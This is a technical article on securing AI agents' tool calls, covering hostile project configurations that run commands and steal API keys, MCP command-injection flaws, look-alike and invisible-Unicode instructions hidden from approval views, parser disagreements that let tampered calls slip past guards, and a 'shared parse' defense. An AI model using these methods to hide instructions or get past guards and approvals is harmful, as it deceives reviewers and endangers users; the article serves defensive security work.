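People who write rules can misread paths too. In Claude Code's rules, a path that starts with a single slash is relative to a directory that depends on which settings file contains the rule, not to the root of the file system. A rule in a user's personal settings that denies `/secrets/**` protects a folder inside Claude Code's own settings directory, but not a project's `secrets` folder.

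### Configuration that starts programs

Cursor's protected file mattered because configuration can name programs to run. An agent may start programs named in a downloaded project's settings files, even though those files look like data to the developer. *Caught in the Hook* (Donenfeld and Vanunu, 2026) showed this in Claude Code (CVE-2025-59536 and CVE-2026-21852). A hostile project could use hooks (commands that run at set points in a session), MCP server settings and environment variables to run an attacker's commands and steal the user's Anthropic API keys when the user opened the project.

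A guard on tool calls can't stop code that runs before the first call. Li found an agent that checked the state of the project's Git repository at startup. That check ran a program named in the repository's configuration, outside the sandbox and before the model had done anything.

The largest dispute over such settings concerns MCP. A client can start a tool server as a local process and exchange messages with it through standard input and output, which MCP calls the STDIO transport. The settings for this transport contain a command and its arguments. In April 2026, OX Security's *The Mother of All AI Supply Chains* called the design a critical vulnerability because the official SDKs run whatever command they receive. If the command doesn't start a tool server, the client reports an error, but only after the command has run.

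This is dangerous when an application lets someone else fill in those settings. OX Security found several ways this happened:

- The web interface of Letta AI, a platform for building agents, offered only remote connections, but its server also accepted the local-process type from anyone who altered the request.
- Flowise, another agent builder, allowed only certain commands and removed special characters. One of the allowed commands had an option that runs any other command.
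- In the code editor Windsurf, the agent could edit the MCP settings file itself, so a prompt injection could add an entry that ran at once (CVE-2026-30615). OX's list gives no patch for this one.

OX asked Anthropic to restrict the SDKs to commands the developer had listed in advance, or to require an explicit setting for running arbitrary ones. According to OX, Anthropic declined, called the behavior "expected" and said checking the input was the developer's responsibility. Tom's Hardware also reported the refusal and noted that Anthropic had donated MCP to the Linux Foundation's Agentic AI Foundation the previous December.

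Anthropic's position is reasonable as a description of the SDK, since a function that starts a local program has to accept a command. OX's figures of 150 million downloads and up to 200,000 vulnerable instances don't show how many applications let an outsider write the settings. But OX found the same mistake in many separate products, which suggests that developers were treating the setting as a connection address. A list of permitted commands would have prevented much of this, but only if it also fixed the arguments, as the Flowise case shows. Whatever the SDK does, a reviewer should treat permission to edit these settings as permission to run commands.

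The format of a settings file can also cause disagreement. In YAML, a common configuration format, an unquoted `no` means false in version 1.1 but is ordinary text under the standard rules of version 1.2. If a review tool and an agent use different versions, one could read `network: no` as false and the other as the string `"no"`, which Python and JavaScript treat as true in a condition. Some programs also accept JSON with comments or trailing commas. A scanner with a strict parser can't read such a file, and should report a failure instead of skipping it.

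### Tools that share a name

An agent connected to several MCP servers combines their tool lists into one, and two servers may offer tools with the same name. *Closed-World Resolution Against Tool Hallucination in LLM Agents* (2026) classifies the resulting faults as merge errors. Each server's list is valid by itself, so checking the servers one at a time can't find these errors. If a less trusted server's tool has the same name as a trusted server's tool, the harness may call the less trusted tool when the model's call was meant for the trusted one.

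Adding the server's name to each tool's name doesn't prevent calls to the wrong server unless the harness routes calls by the combined name. *A First Look at the Security Issues in the Model Context Protocol* (2025) reports that Cursor added such prefixes, so the model could choose between two tools with the same original name. But Cursor called whichever tool came first in its list, which followed the order of the configuration file. If the model chose the other tool, a person who approved that choice would have approved a call to the wrong server.

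Combined names can be ambiguous. Claude Code joins the server's name and the tool's name with a double underscore, so if the server's name also contains a double underscore, the combined name can be split in two ways. Anthropic's documentation gives the example of servers called `reports` and `reports__v2`. Claude Code resolves the ambiguity cautiously, so an allow rule for `mcp__reports` covers only `reports`, while a deny rule with the same text covers both servers.

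Different tool names can also look identical. *MCP-38* (2026), a catalog of threats to MCP, includes tool names that replace ordinary letters with look-alike characters from other alphabets. Software treats the altered name and the original as separate tools, but a person reading an approval prompt may not notice the difference. Showing which server a tool comes from helps with both problems.

### Text that a reviewer can't see

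A model can receive characters that a reviewer can't see on screen. *Unicode TAG-Block Concealment of Tool-Metadata Payloads in the Model Context Protocol* (Rashidi, 2026) examines characters that are invisible in common terminals, chat windows and code editors. One block of Unicode contains invisible counterparts of the basic Latin letters, so a tool's description can include whole sentences that an approval window doesn't show.

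Rashidi tried eight ways of placing hostile instructions in what a tool server sends, including descriptions, schemas, names and error messages, and all eight reached the model's context. Four got past a filter that looked for suspicious phrases. One of those four, invisible text, was also missing from the view shown to a person for approval. The results were the same with three Python libraries for building MCP servers, as expected if the libraries just pass text along. Rashidi used a reference client and a sample filter, and ended the test once the text reached the context, so the results don't show which commercial clients hide such text or how often a model would obey it.

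The same characters can appear in the instruction files that many projects keep for coding agents, and someone reviewing a change might not notice them. Text can also be hidden in a terminal, which interprets certain character sequences as commands to move the cursor, change colors or erase part of the screen. If a client prints a tool's description without removing these sequences, later text can cover earlier text on the screen, but the model still receives all of it.

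Deleting hidden characters only from the approval view would make it less accurate. The client should either remove them before the text reaches either the person or the model, or show them as visible codes. Visible codes are often better because some invisible characters have legitimate uses, such as in the flag emoji for Scotland and Wales.

An accurate view can also go out of date. MCP lets a server announce that its tools have changed so that the client will fetch the new list. But in Rashidi's tests, a server replaced a harmless description after the user had approved it, and the protocol didn't require a new approval. A client can store the exact text the user approved and ask for approval again whenever any of it changes.

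## Deciding how strictly each component should read its input

When a component receives a malformed or ambiguous message, it can reject the message (strict parsing) or guess what the sender meant (lenient parsing). Internet engineers have argued over this choice since 1980, and most of their arguments apply to agents. Agents differ in that the sender is often a language model, which keeps making small mistakes but can also read an error message and try again.

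### Postel's advice and its critics

In his 1980 specification of the Internet Protocol, Jon Postel acknowledged that people might interpret it differently, and advised that an implementation be "conservative in its sending behavior, and liberal in its receiving behavior". Engineers call this the robustness principle, or Postel's law. It helped programs by different authors communicate despite imperfect specifications.

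In *A Patch for Postel's Robustness Principle*, Sassaman, Patterson and Bratus (2012) point out that Postel's TCP specification limited tolerance to errors "where the meaning is still clear". A 1989 version of the principle told programmers to assume that the network was full of malevolent senders. They blame much of the internet's insecurity on programmers who took the principle as permission to fix ambiguous messages silently. They argue that nobody can tell whether a damaged message is clear by looking at it alone, because that depends on which other messages the protocol allows. They therefore consider tolerance safe only in simple formats. For example, a receiver can safely tolerate an unknown error code in a fixed-length field because the code doesn't affect how it parses the rest of the message. They would replace Postel's line with "Be definite about what you accept".

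Eric Allman, who wrote the mail program Sendmail, had looked for a middle ground a year earlier in *The Robustness Principle Reconsidered* (2011). Suppose a protocol has a reserved field that senders must set to zero. If receivers ignore the field, version 2 of the protocol can use it without breaking older software. But if a faulty sender leaves random data there, nobody will notice until version 2 starts using the field. A program that forwards messages can damage those sent between two newer programs if it sets the unknown field to zero, even though that seems like the conservative choice. An agent gateway also has to decide whether to keep or clear fields it doesn't recognize.

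Allman recommended moderation in how strictly programs read input, such as accepting overlong lines in an email but rejecting stray characters in a security certificate. Sassaman and colleagues replied that this balance is possible only if the protocol's messages are simple.

The Internet Architecture Board, which oversees the internet's technical design, published its own critique, *Maintaining Robust Protocols* (Thomson and Schinazi, 2023), which describes how tolerance perpetuates itself. If receivers accept an error, the faulty sender works, so nobody fixes it, and every later receiver has to accept the error too. In the encryption protocol TLS, some servers dropped connections whose opening message ended with an empty extension. Those servers were so common that client developers had to make sure the message always ended with something else. The paper concludes that most implementations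 of a protocol tend to end up either enforcing the rules or tolerating the same violations.

They recommend treating errors as fatal, telling the sender explicitly what went wrong, and regularly repairing the specification. They recommend this only for software that people can update. Even so, the board's approval was "broad but not unanimous". Thomson had argued this more bluntly in *The Harmful Consequences of the Robustness Principle* (2017), a draft with "postel-was-wrong" in its file name.

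This advice suits MCP because the protocol is young, its maintainers revise it often, and most of its software is easy to update. Thomson and Schinazi also consider tolerance most harmful in early implementations, because later ones copy what the early ones accept. The advice suits models less well because it depends on an error reaching a developer who then fixes the sender for good. A model that receives an error can correct the current call, but it may make the same mistake in the next session. A harness should therefore count the errors it returns, so that a developer can see when a prompt or schema needs changing.

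### The case for repairing a model's calls

The best argument for leniency is that rejection can discard good work even when the model's meaning is clear. *Unprompted coordination through shared memory in LLM agents* (2026) reports an accidental example. In one phase of the experiment, the parser required each reply to be a single JSON value, and it rejected 309 replies from Claude Haiku 4.5 because the model had written prose before the JSON. Taking the text from the first opening brace to the last closing brace would have recovered 308 of them. Instead, 138 agents were disqualified for failing a second time, and the model lost all 50 of its simulated worlds. It had lost none in an earlier phase, which used different prompts and the more lenient parser.

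Wang and Sang (2026), in *Interface-Induced Trajectory Censoring*, found an even larger effect in the software that extracts calls from a model's raw text. A template specifies how the model should write its calls, and a parser looks for calls in that form. Qwen2.5-Coder-7B scored 0.00 on a set of simple function calls with the settings documented for its model family, and 0.96 with a template and parser made for that model. In a test of 200 requests, replacing both the template and the parser recovered 196 calls, while replacing either one alone recovered none.

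The parser had followed its own rules, but the server returned a normal response with an empty list of calls, just as it does when a model decides not to use a tool. An error message would have exposed the mismatch on the first run, so this result counts against silent rejection more than against strict parsing. A lenient parser would have saved the calls but hidden the misconfiguration. When Wang and Sang searched 100 of the stored responses for anything that looked like a JSON call, they recovered 97 calls that fitted the schema.

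Software clients also differ, and strict parsing can block real users, as it did when MCP's Python SDK rejected the version headers of popular coding agents.

#### How often models make these mistakes

Published rates of malformed output vary too much to give a general figure. *Beyond Successful Play* (2026), a study of models playing a hiding game, reports 24 repairs in 5,000 decisions under one set of conditions and 1 in 1,000 under another. *You Know What I Mean* (2026) found malformed final answers, not tool calls, in 0.2% to 3.8% of runs, depending on the model. In *Stargazer* (2026), an astronomy benchmark, Qwen-3.5-Plus and Kimi-K2.5 often submitted malformed JSON. A repair parser fixed problems such as trailing commas and unquoted names, but it couldn't recover a substantial share of the submissions, and each failure used up one of the agent's limited steps.

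There is less evidence that repair helps agents complete whole tasks. When Wang and Sang corrected the template and parser, the number of executed calls on 115 customer-service tasks from τ-bench rose from 0 to 636, but the number of solved tasks rose only from 7 to 10, which could be chance. *The Tool Decathlon* (2025) found that, for most models, success was lower when there were more tool-call errors. However, those errors included calls to nonexistent tools and errors during execution, and a hard task could cause both the errors and the failure.

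#### How much a repair guesses

Removing the prose around a complete JSON object doesn't change the call. The repair in *Beyond Successful Play* was almost as cautious, recovering the final action from malformed JSON only if the text contained exactly one complete field for that action.

Other repairs have to guess where a value ends. In *Self-Improvement Memory Enables Continual Recursive Self-Improvement* (2026), a model put C code into a JSON string without escaping the code's quotation marks, so the parser rejected the command. The added repair step treats a quotation mark as the end of the string if the next expected field name follows it. This is a sensible guess, but no JSON standard contains such a rule. If the guard and the executor each received the original text, both would need exactly the same rule.

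A lenient parser can also accept wrong answers that a strict one would reject. In *Towards Robust Numerical Claim Verification* (2026), a strict parser rejected 58.3% of one model's outputs. A relaxed parser that took the first valid label anywhere in the response cut this to 1.9%, and overall accuracy rose from 85.7% to 90.2%. But on one group of true claims, average accuracy fell from 79.1% to 71.5%, because many of the recovered answers were wrong. The model's long responses were less reliable on those claims, and the strict parser had happened to reject them.

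The most dangerous repair supplies a decision the model never made. The code for *Collective cooperation without individual fidelity in LLM agents* (2026) tries a request up to ten times by default, then falls back on the choice `GREEN`. This fallback never ran in the main experiments. In an agent that can spend money or delete files, an equivalent default would trigger an action nobody requested.

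*Action-Space Shaping for LLM Agents* (2026) compared rejecting wrong calls with guessing what the model meant. The researchers changed the form of a set of tools, for example by merging them all into one, and models often kept calling the original tools by name. In the merged version, executing what the model evidently meant, instead of rejecting the call, raised one model's success rate by 69 percentage points. In some other combinations of model and tool format, rejecting the call and letting the model retry did better, by as much as 13 points. Even when software can decode a wrong call, the resulting action may not be the best one.

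### What rejection costs with and without a retry

Suppose that 1% of a model's calls are malformed, that a task needs 20 calls, and that errors are independent. The chance that all 20 calls are well-formed is 0.99²⁰, or about 82%. If strict parsing rejects every malformed call and a rejection ends the task, about 18% of tasks will fail for this reason.

If the harness instead returns an error and allows one retry per call, a call fails only when both attempts are malformed, which has a probability of 0.01 × 0.01, or 1 in 10,000. About 0.2% of 20-call tasks then fail, and the retries add an average of one call per five tasks.

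| Malformed calls | Tasks with at least one rejection | Tasks that fail with one retry per call |
|---|---|---|
| 0.1% | 2% | 0.002% |
| 0.5% | 10% | 0.05% |
| 1% | 18% | 0.2% |
| 4% | 56% | 3% |

The errors are often not independent. If a model that has just made a mistake has a 50% chance of repeating it, a 1% error rate leaves 9.5% of tasks failing after retries, compared with 0.2% if the errors were independent. The 138 agents that failed twice show that a model can repeat an error persistently. A developer should then change the prompt, remove the surrounding prose before parsing, or constrain the output. For occasional errors, a retry gives most of the benefit of a repair without guessing what the model meant.

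The model needs a useful error message for the retry to work. In the Agentic AI Foundation's bank transfer demonstration, the error names the failed rule, and the model then corrects the call. However, the demonstration's schema contains the approval code that large transfers require, so a model can pass the check by copying the code. The article says that a production system should verify the authorization on the server and not publish the code. Error messages should likewise help the model fix the format of a call without revealing how to get past a permission check.

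### Constraining what the model can write

Constrained decoding prevents many malformed calls. A model generates text one token (a word or part of a word) at a time, by assigning a probability to every possible next token. The decoder checks which tokens could continue a valid output, sets the probability of all the others to zero, and rescales the remaining probabilities to add up to 1.

For example, suppose the weather tool's `unit` field allows only `celsius` and `fahrenheit`, and each value is one token. If the model assigns 60% probability to `celsius`, 10% to `fahrenheit` and 30% to `C`, the decoder removes `C` and rescales the other two to about 86% and 14%.

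Nguyen, Silva and colleagues (2026), in *Constrained Decoding*, prove that this can't make a correct answer less likely under certain conditions. Let *Z*ₜ be the total probability that the model gives to the permitted tokens at step *t*. An answer that had probability *P* without the constraint has this probability with it:

*P* / (*Z*₁ × *Z*₂ × … × *Z*ₜ)

Each *Z* is at most 1, so the result is at least *P*. The proof assumes that the constraint allows the correct answer and that the prompt and the model's preceding reasoning stay the same.

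Constrained decoding and retries can also produce different mixes of valid calls. Suppose a model starts a call to tool A half the time and always completes it correctly. The other half of the time it starts a call to tool B, but only one in ten of those is valid. If the harness rejects invalid calls and retries until one is valid, 91% of accepted calls go to tool A. With constrained decoding, every call to tool B is valid, so each tool gets half the calls. A team that replaces retries with constrained decoding may therefore see its agent use different tools, even though every accepted call is valid under both methods.

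#### Measured effects on accuracy

Earlier studies found that constrained decoding made models less accurate. Nguyen and colleagues trace most of that loss to differences in prompts and output formats. They tested open models with up to 32 billion parameters on reasoning problems. When both methods used the same prompt and required format, constrained decoding matched or beat free generation, with gains of up to 17.4%.

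*Repair, Not Improvement* (Lee, 2026) summarizes another 2026 study that measured the effect of asking for JSON separately from the effect of enforcing it. Asking for JSON lowered scores by an average of 3.9 percentage points, and enforcing it lowered them by 1.6 more. The second figure also includes the effect of ending the output sooner, because a grammar determines where generation stops as well as which tokens the output can contain. Very small models may do worse. According to Lee, *The Constraint Tax* (2026) found that in models with fewer than 3 billion parameters, constraints made every output valid but lowered the accuracy of the answers.

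These studies mostly measured how well models answer questions. In tool calling, a constraint can also improve or worsen the model's choice of action. Llama-3.1-8B had a tool for testing code, but it often tried to call the function it was supposed to write. Wang and Sang found that strict mode cut such calls from 22 in 100 problems to none and raised the number of solved problems from 44 to 61.

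Lee tested the opposite risk, that a constraint makes a model call a tool when it should call none. Lee gave three small Qwen models a request and ten tool names, and they had to pick the right tool or answer "None". The constraint allowed all eleven answers. For the smallest model in English, limited to a one-line answer with or without the constraint, the constraint raised accuracy on requests that needed a tool from 16.5% to 43.0% but lowered it on requests that needed none from 59.0% to 35.5%. Compared with completely free generation, the largest loss on requests that needed no tool was 29.5 points. In other cases, the constraint turned a wrong answer into a correct "None". This happened 698 times, and 545 of the original answers had been unreadable. The models had at most 4 billion parameters, so the size of the loss may not apply to larger ones, but an operator can easily test for it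 with requests that need no tool.

Constraining the wrong part of a model's output can prevent tool calls. Lee describes a study in which a JSON schema applied to the model's whole reply. The models marked their tool calls with a tag, but the schema forbade the tag's opening bracket, so the models could not call any tools.

#### What strict mode guarantees

Anthropic's *Strict tool use* describes strict mode as guaranteeing that a tool's inputs match the schema. OpenAI recommends always using its own strict mode, which it contrasts with "best effort". Both modes support only part of JSON Schema. OpenAI's also requires every object to forbid undeclared fields and list all its fields as required, so developers make a field optional by allowing it to be null. A guard must then treat null the same way the executor does, and either may treat null differently from a missing field.

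As a side effect, these requirements can prevent two common ambiguities in the text that the model writes. If a grammar lists every permitted field once and in a fixed order, it can't produce a repeated name or one with altered letter case.

The guarantee has gaps even there. OpenAI turns strict mode off when a fine-tuned model makes several calls in one turn, and its custom tools accept free text. A length limit can cut off any output before the closing brace. *Strict tool calling*, from the documentation of the open-source inference server mistral.rs, notes that strict mode constrains only the arguments and doesn't make the model call a tool. Like any schema check, strict mode can also pass a call that shouldn't run.

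Constrained decoding has no effect after the model finishes writing. It doesn't stop a gateway from rewriting a call or ensure that the guard and the executor parse the call the same way. An attacker can also bypass constrained decoding by sending messages directly to a tool server. A guard therefore has to validate every call, even if the provider promises valid output.

### How much of MCP is optional

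A specification can be lenient by making rules optional. Yang, Bai and Lu (2026), in *Compatibility at a Cost*, argue that this has made MCP insecure. They counted 275 clauses in the June 2025 revision, of which only 59 (21.5%) were unconditional requirements. Another 78 applied only in certain circumstances, such as when a server uses HTTP, and the remaining 138 were recommendations or permissions.

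They then checked which clauses the ten official SDKs implemented. A program extracted the relevant functions and the conditions for calling them, and a language model judged whether the code satisfied each clause. This produced 1,270 apparent gaps. Experts reviewed 20 gaps for each SDK and found that 14% were false alarms overall and 35% were for the Python SDK alone.

A second automated step marked 1,265 of the 1,270 gaps as exploitable, which the paper presents as potential risks. That total is much weaker evidence than the list of gaps. The step checked whether a missing clause would let an attacker control a message's content or timing, and almost everything passed because almost every rule about messages concerns one or the other. For example, it counted the lack of a setting for how often to send a "ping" message as a denial-of-service risk. The experts reviewed only the first step,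 and the false-alarm rates they found suggest that more than 150 of the gaps don't exist and so can't be exploited.

The researchers submitted 26 reports, and maintainers acknowledged 20. Of the 20 reports sent to the Python SDK, 15 were labeled "ready for work", and maintainers gave five reports high priority. But the reports to SDK maintainers left out how an attacker could exploit the gap, so the label is evidence only that something was missing. The paper describes the 26 reports as a random sample in one place and as a manually written subset in another, so their acceptance rate can't be used to estimate the rate for the other findings.

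The paper's analysis of ten SDKs found that they missed unconditional requirements about as often as other clauses. There were 275 gaps among 590 chances to implement an unconditional requirement, or 47%. For all other clauses, the rows of the paper's table add up to 995 gaps among 2,160 chances, or 46%. These figures don't support the paper's main explanation, which is that developers implement the mandatory rules and skip the optional ones. One of the most serious findings also concerns a "MUST NOT". The Python SDK's client checked that an access token existed and hadn't expired, but not that it came from the right authorization server, so it could send one server's token to another.

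Yang, Bai and Lu want MCP's designers to make a small set of important clauses mandatory. A mandatory clause would help only if the user can trust the component that has to follow it. In their leading example, the Python SDK doesn't notify clients when a server changes its tools, so a malicious server can change a description unnoticed. But a malicious server could leave out the notification even if its SDK supported it, so the client still has to check for changes itself.

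### Where strict and lenient parsing both fall short

Strict parsing doesn't ensure agreement when the specification leaves a choice open. Allman notes that two engineers can follow an ambiguous specification correctly and still produce programs that can't communicate. For example, when a JSON object repeats a name, two parsers that accept nothing outside the grammar can still return different calls. The airline attack would also pass a strict JSON parser, because names that differ only in letter case are distinct and valid. A schema that forbids undeclared fields would catch the attack, but only if the extra name reaches the guard.

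Even one company's validators can give different results for the same schema. Anthropic's *Structured outputs* explains that the company's Java SDK checks a schema locally before the API does. An outdated SDK can reject a schema that the API would accept, and the SDK can accept an unsupported `format` value that the API then rejects. Both cases end in an error, so they cause inconvenience rather than a security problem.

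Lenient parsing doesn't have to produce disagreement. BGP, the protocol that directs traffic between internet networks, once required a router to end its session with a neighbor that sent an invalid update. Many operators ignored the rule and discarded only the affected route. Thomson and Schinazi describe how a later standard replaced the rule with exact instructions for each kind of error, so that all routers following it tolerate errors in the same way. They distinguish this from Postel's advice, which left each programmer to decide what to tolerate.

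Agreement between the guard and the executor matters more than strictness, so a lenient parser can be safe if it runs once, before the guard, and every later component receives only its output. Strictness makes agreement easier to achieve and test, because components that reject malformed input can't interpret it in different ways.

How strict a component should be also depends on who can correct the error. A model can retry a rejected call within seconds, and a developer can fix a settings file, but a user whose client sends a slightly wrong header may have to wait for the client to be updated.

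| Boundary | For strict parsing | For lenient parsing | Policy |
|---|---|---|---|
| Model output, read by the harness | A repair can create a call that the model never made | Small slips are common, and the meaning is often clear | Constrain the output where possible. Remove surrounding text only if exactly one complete call remains. Otherwise return an error, allow a retry and count the failures |
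| Guard | Its verdict is valid only for the call as it parsed it | Rejection blocks some harmless calls | Reject repeated names, undeclared fields and values of the wrong type, and explain the format error to the model |
| Gateway | It can turn an ambiguous message into a valid one and remove the evidence | New protocol revisions add fields that an older gateway doesn't recognize | Reject ambiguous messages. Preserve unknown fields only where the protocol defines a place for extensions |
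| Executor | A wrong guess takes effect immediately | Clients differ, for example in sending numbers as strings | Accept only the form that the guard approved, and do any type conversion before the guard's check |
| Configuration | A setting can start a program or remove a restriction, and its author can correct a mistake | People find comments and trailing commas useful, and a typing error can stop a service | Name the exact format, use the same parser for review and loading, and stop with a clear error if parsing fails |

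## Making the approved call the call that runs

However strict a guard is, it can't control how the executor parses the original text. Santos-Grueiro and Romero-Ruiz propose a *shared parse*, in which one component parses the original text and both the guard and the executor use the result. It has four steps:

1. Parse the complete call once, including any argument that holds JSON text inside a string.
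2. Keep only the fields in the approved schema, at every level of nesting, and fill in that schema's defaults.
3. Let the guard judge the resulting object. A guard that searches text, such as a data-loss filter, gets text written from the object.
4. Run that object. If the executor is in another process, send it the call in canonical form, with a seal that also covers the call's ID.

In the airline attack, the tampered call holds a stranger's reservation number under the correct field name and the user's own number under the same name with different capitalization. If the shared parser matches names exactly, it keeps the stranger's number and drops the other field, which the schema doesn't list, and the guard refuses the call. If the shared parser ignores letter case and keeps the last match, the object contains the user's own number, and the executor cancels the user's own booking. Either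 way, the executor runs only what the guard approved, so the parser doesn't have to resolve the ambiguity correctly.

### Parsing strings and dropping fields

The first step covers strings because some tools accept a whole JSON document as a string argument and parse it themselves. The survey of deployed tools found 24 such tools on six servers. Santos-Grueiro and Romero-Ruiz asked models to copy a settings document exactly into such a string, and a name with altered letter case survived in 82 of 84 calls. When they replayed those 82 calls, a Python guard approved a read every time and a Go executor used the attacker's value. An attacker only needs to control a document that the model reads to do this.

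A tool that expects a string can still receive one, provided that the shared parser's component writes it from the parsed value.

The second step stops the tool server that added a field to collect user data. The shared parse removed the added field from all 50 file-reader calls written with the attacker's note and from 140 calls to the τ-bench tools, and no user data reached the attacker. The attacker's server then rejected each call because its own schema required the missing field, so the attack ended in a visible error. Operators can get much of this protection without the rest of the design by setting `additionalProperties` to false in the approved schema. With that setting, the guard denied all 74 file-reader calls and 133 τ-bench calls that contained the added field.

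Dropping an unknown field lets a harmless call continue, but it hides an attempted attack unless the log records the drop. Santos-Grueiro and Romero-Ruiz advise SDK authors to reject input outright when its meaning depends on the parser, such as a call with a repeated field name or two field names that differ only in letter case.

Filling in defaults also closes the gap in the file-sharing example, because the guard then receives the `public` setting that the model left out.

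### Canonical JSON

Within one process, a library can pass the same in-memory object to the guard and then to the tool, so the tool receives what the guard approved unless something changes the object in between. Kodathala, Pollishetty and Cargill (2026) found in *Approve What, Exactly?* that in the agent framework CrewAI, a later hook can change arguments that an earlier hook approved.

Between processes, the call travels as text and the executor has to parse it again. That is safe only if the text leaves its parser no choices. A canonical form helps by allowing only one way to write each piece of data. The JSON Canonicalization Scheme (JCS), which Rundgren, Jordan and Erdtman define in *RFC 8785*, would turn this request for a forecast

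```json
{ "unit": "celsius",
  "location": "Troms\u00f8",
  "days": 3.0 }
```

into this:

```json
{"days":3,"location":"Tromsø","unit":"celsius"}
```

The canonical version has sorted names, no spaces between items, the letter *ø* instead of an escape, and `3` instead of `3.0`. JCS also sorts the names in nested objects but leaves arrays in their original order. It escapes only quotation marks, backslashes and control characters, and writes numbers as JavaScript does. The result is still ordinary JSON, so existing parsers can read it.

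JCS accepts only data that fits I-JSON, a restricted profile of JSON from Bray's *RFC 7493* (2015). I-JSON forbids repeated names, including names that match only after their escapes are decoded. It also forbids unpaired surrogates, the half-characters that some parsers drop. It recommends strings for integers too large for JavaScript to hold exactly. A receiver may reject any message that breaks these rules, and a protocol can require it to. I-JSON is on the internet standards track, while JCS is an informational document.

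Canonical form solves only part of the problem, because the program that produces it works on data a parser has already read. If that parser silently discarded one copy of a repeated name, the output contains only the remaining copy. The parser therefore has to reject repeated names itself. I-JSON treats names that differ in letter case, or by a null character at the end, as distinct, so canonical form keeps both, and only the approved schema removes the extra one.

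Two programs can also produce different canonical text for the same call. Kodathala and colleagues tested Microsoft's Agent Governance Toolkit, which formats decimal numbers as Python does rather than as JCS requires. Three of their five sample numbers would have produced a different fingerprint in a checker written in another language. The checker would refuse a valid call, which is inconvenient but safe. Rundgren and colleagues describe a similar problem when parsers convert strings as they read them. If a parser turns the string `"055"` into a number and the program later writes it back as `"55"`, the text no longer matches. Programs should leave strings unchanged until after the check.

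Bray also recommends that protocols require receivers to ignore names they don't recognize, which lets a protocol add fields without breaking older software. In an agent, this is dangerous if the guard ignores a field and the executor uses it. The shared parse prevents this by dropping the field before either receives the call.

### What a seal proves

The seal in the fourth step is a short code that the guard computes from the call, its unique ID and a secret key. The executor, which has the same key, recomputes the code from what it received and refuses the call if the two codes differ. It compares the codes before parsing the call, so the comparison can't depend on how its parser reads the text.

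The signature scheme outlined in *RFC 8785* instead puts the signature in a field of the JSON object, so the receiver has to parse the message, remove the signature and rebuild the canonical text before checking it. Rundgren and colleagues tell applications to confirm first that the message fits I-JSON. Even so, the code that checks the signature and the code that runs the tool can disagree about what the message contains if each parses it separately, so a tool server that uses this scheme should run the call using the object it verified.

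Including the ID in the seal prevents an approval for one call from letting another run. The executor runs the call only under its sealed ID and seals the result with the same ID. The model receives only results whose seal matches a call. In the call-ID experiments, this reduced the runs in which the denied deletion took place from 10 of 18 to none.

A valid seal shows that someone with the key approved this text for this ID, and that nobody without the key has changed it since. It doesn't show that the guard's policy was right, that a person saw the call, or that the executor did what the call specified. Because both sides hold the key, it can't show which of them made the seal. An exact copy of a sealed call also has a valid seal. A time limit blocks old copies, but to block recent ones the executor has to store the one-time values of the calls it has already run.

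### How the five defenses compare

Santos-Grueiro and Romero-Ruiz compared the shared parse with four other defenses, assuming that the attacker knows how each one works. The table shows how many attacks succeeded:

| Defense | Repeated name (6 tests) | Null character in a name (2) | Escaped word, raw-text filter (1) | Crafted inputs (7,412) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 6 | 2 | 1 | 361 |
| Strict validation against the schema | 6 | 2 | 1 | 352 |
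| Two parsers compared: Python keeping the first copy, Python keeping the last | 0 | 2 | 1 | Not reported |
| Two parsers compared: Python keeping the last copy, segmentio 0.5.3 | 0 | 0 | 1 | Not reported |
| Check, then forward the original text | 6 | 2 | 1 | 361 |
| Shared parse | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |

The fifth defense, a provider's strict mode, isn't in the table because it constrains only what the model writes, and these attacks change the text afterwards.

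The crafted inputs combine changes to names, values and numbers. The counts of 361 and 352 come from a single pairing of a guard that keeps the first copy of a repeated name with an executor that uses Python's standard parser. They aren't estimates of how often a deployed stack would fail. The shared parse also let no crafted input through when tested with several other executors, including Go's decoder and both MCP SDKs. It blocked none of the 1,120 harmless calls that commercial models had written in an earlier test. In 200 of those, it filled in a default the model had left out.

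Strict validation stopped only nine of the successful inputs, because the executor still builds its own object from the original text.

Check-then-forward fails for the same reason, and it let through as many inputs as having no defense. The executor parses the text a second time, although the arrangement can look like parsing once.

Comparing two parsers catches an input only if they disagree about it. Both Python settings treat a name ending in a null character as a separate name, so comparing them missed that the executor, which used segmentio 0.5.3, read it differently. Using segmentio as the second parser caught it. But when the guard used Go's old decoder, comparing it with segmentio missed the letter-case variants, because both ignore case. Comparing it with a Python parser caught all four variants. No pair helped with the escaped word, because the fault is in a filter that doesn't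 parse.

A team could improve the comparison by using the executor's exact parser, version and settings, but it would have to update its copy whenever the executor changes. A team with access to that parser could usually pass the parsed object to the executor instead.

### What each part of the shared parse adds

The researchers also removed one part of the design at a time and repeated the attacks:

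| Part removed | What then got through |
|---|---|
| Dropping undeclared fields | 48 of 7,412 crafted inputs, on segmentio 0.5.3 |
| Dropping them inside nested objects | 48 of 7,412 nested inputs, on segmentio 0.5.3 |
| Parsing JSON text in strings | 100 to 148 of 7,412 inputs placed in a string, depending on the Go decoder, and all 154 disguised names and escapes that models had copied |
| The seal, for calls | All 14 repeated names and escapes inserted after the guard, on five of six executors |
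| The seal, for results | 16 of 18 forged results |

The first row shows why parsing once and sending canonical text isn't enough. The shared parser treated the name with the null character as an extra field and kept it. When segmentio parsed the canonical text, it merged the two names and used the wrong value.

Sorting probably explains why letter-case variants didn't get through in the same way. Capitals sort before lower-case letters, so a decoder that ignores case and keeps the last match uses the value under the correctly written name. But a name with an extra character at the end sorts after the original and overrides it. The sort order protects against letter-case variants only by accident, and the protection depends on how a tool's fields are named, so it's no reason to keep undeclared fields.

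The seal row is relevant to any stack with a gateway between the guard and the executor. In those tests, the guard worked correctly, but the attacker changed the text afterwards.

### Limits of the shared parse

The tested version doesn't follow `oneOf` or `anyOf`, the JSON Schema keywords for alternative forms. In the survey, only 2.0% of tools used these or the related keywords `allOf` and `$ref`, but those tools were on 23.6% of the servers. An operator with many servers will probably need to rewrite at least one tool's schema or use a better implementation.

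It also doesn't check types. An executor in another process may still convert a quoted number, so the team should check and convert types on the parsed object before the guard's decision.

The parser parses the contents of a string only if the approved schema marks it as JSON text. None of the schemas that Santos-Grueiro and Romero-Ruiz saw has such a mark. The 24 tools that accept JSON in a string mention it only in their descriptions, so for now the operator has to read those descriptions and add the marks. The researchers want MCP to require them. The shared parse doesn't address the same problem in strings that hold shell commands or database queries.

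Someone who steals the key can seal anything, so the key shouldn't be available to the agent or to gateways that only route traffic.

The people who designed the defense also designed the attacks and crafted inputs used to test it, and no independent group has yet reported trying to break it. The result is still more convincing than a bare count of zero, because each failure of the weaker versions has a clear cause and adding the missing part fixes it. The evidence supports the principle more strongly than it supports this particular implementation.

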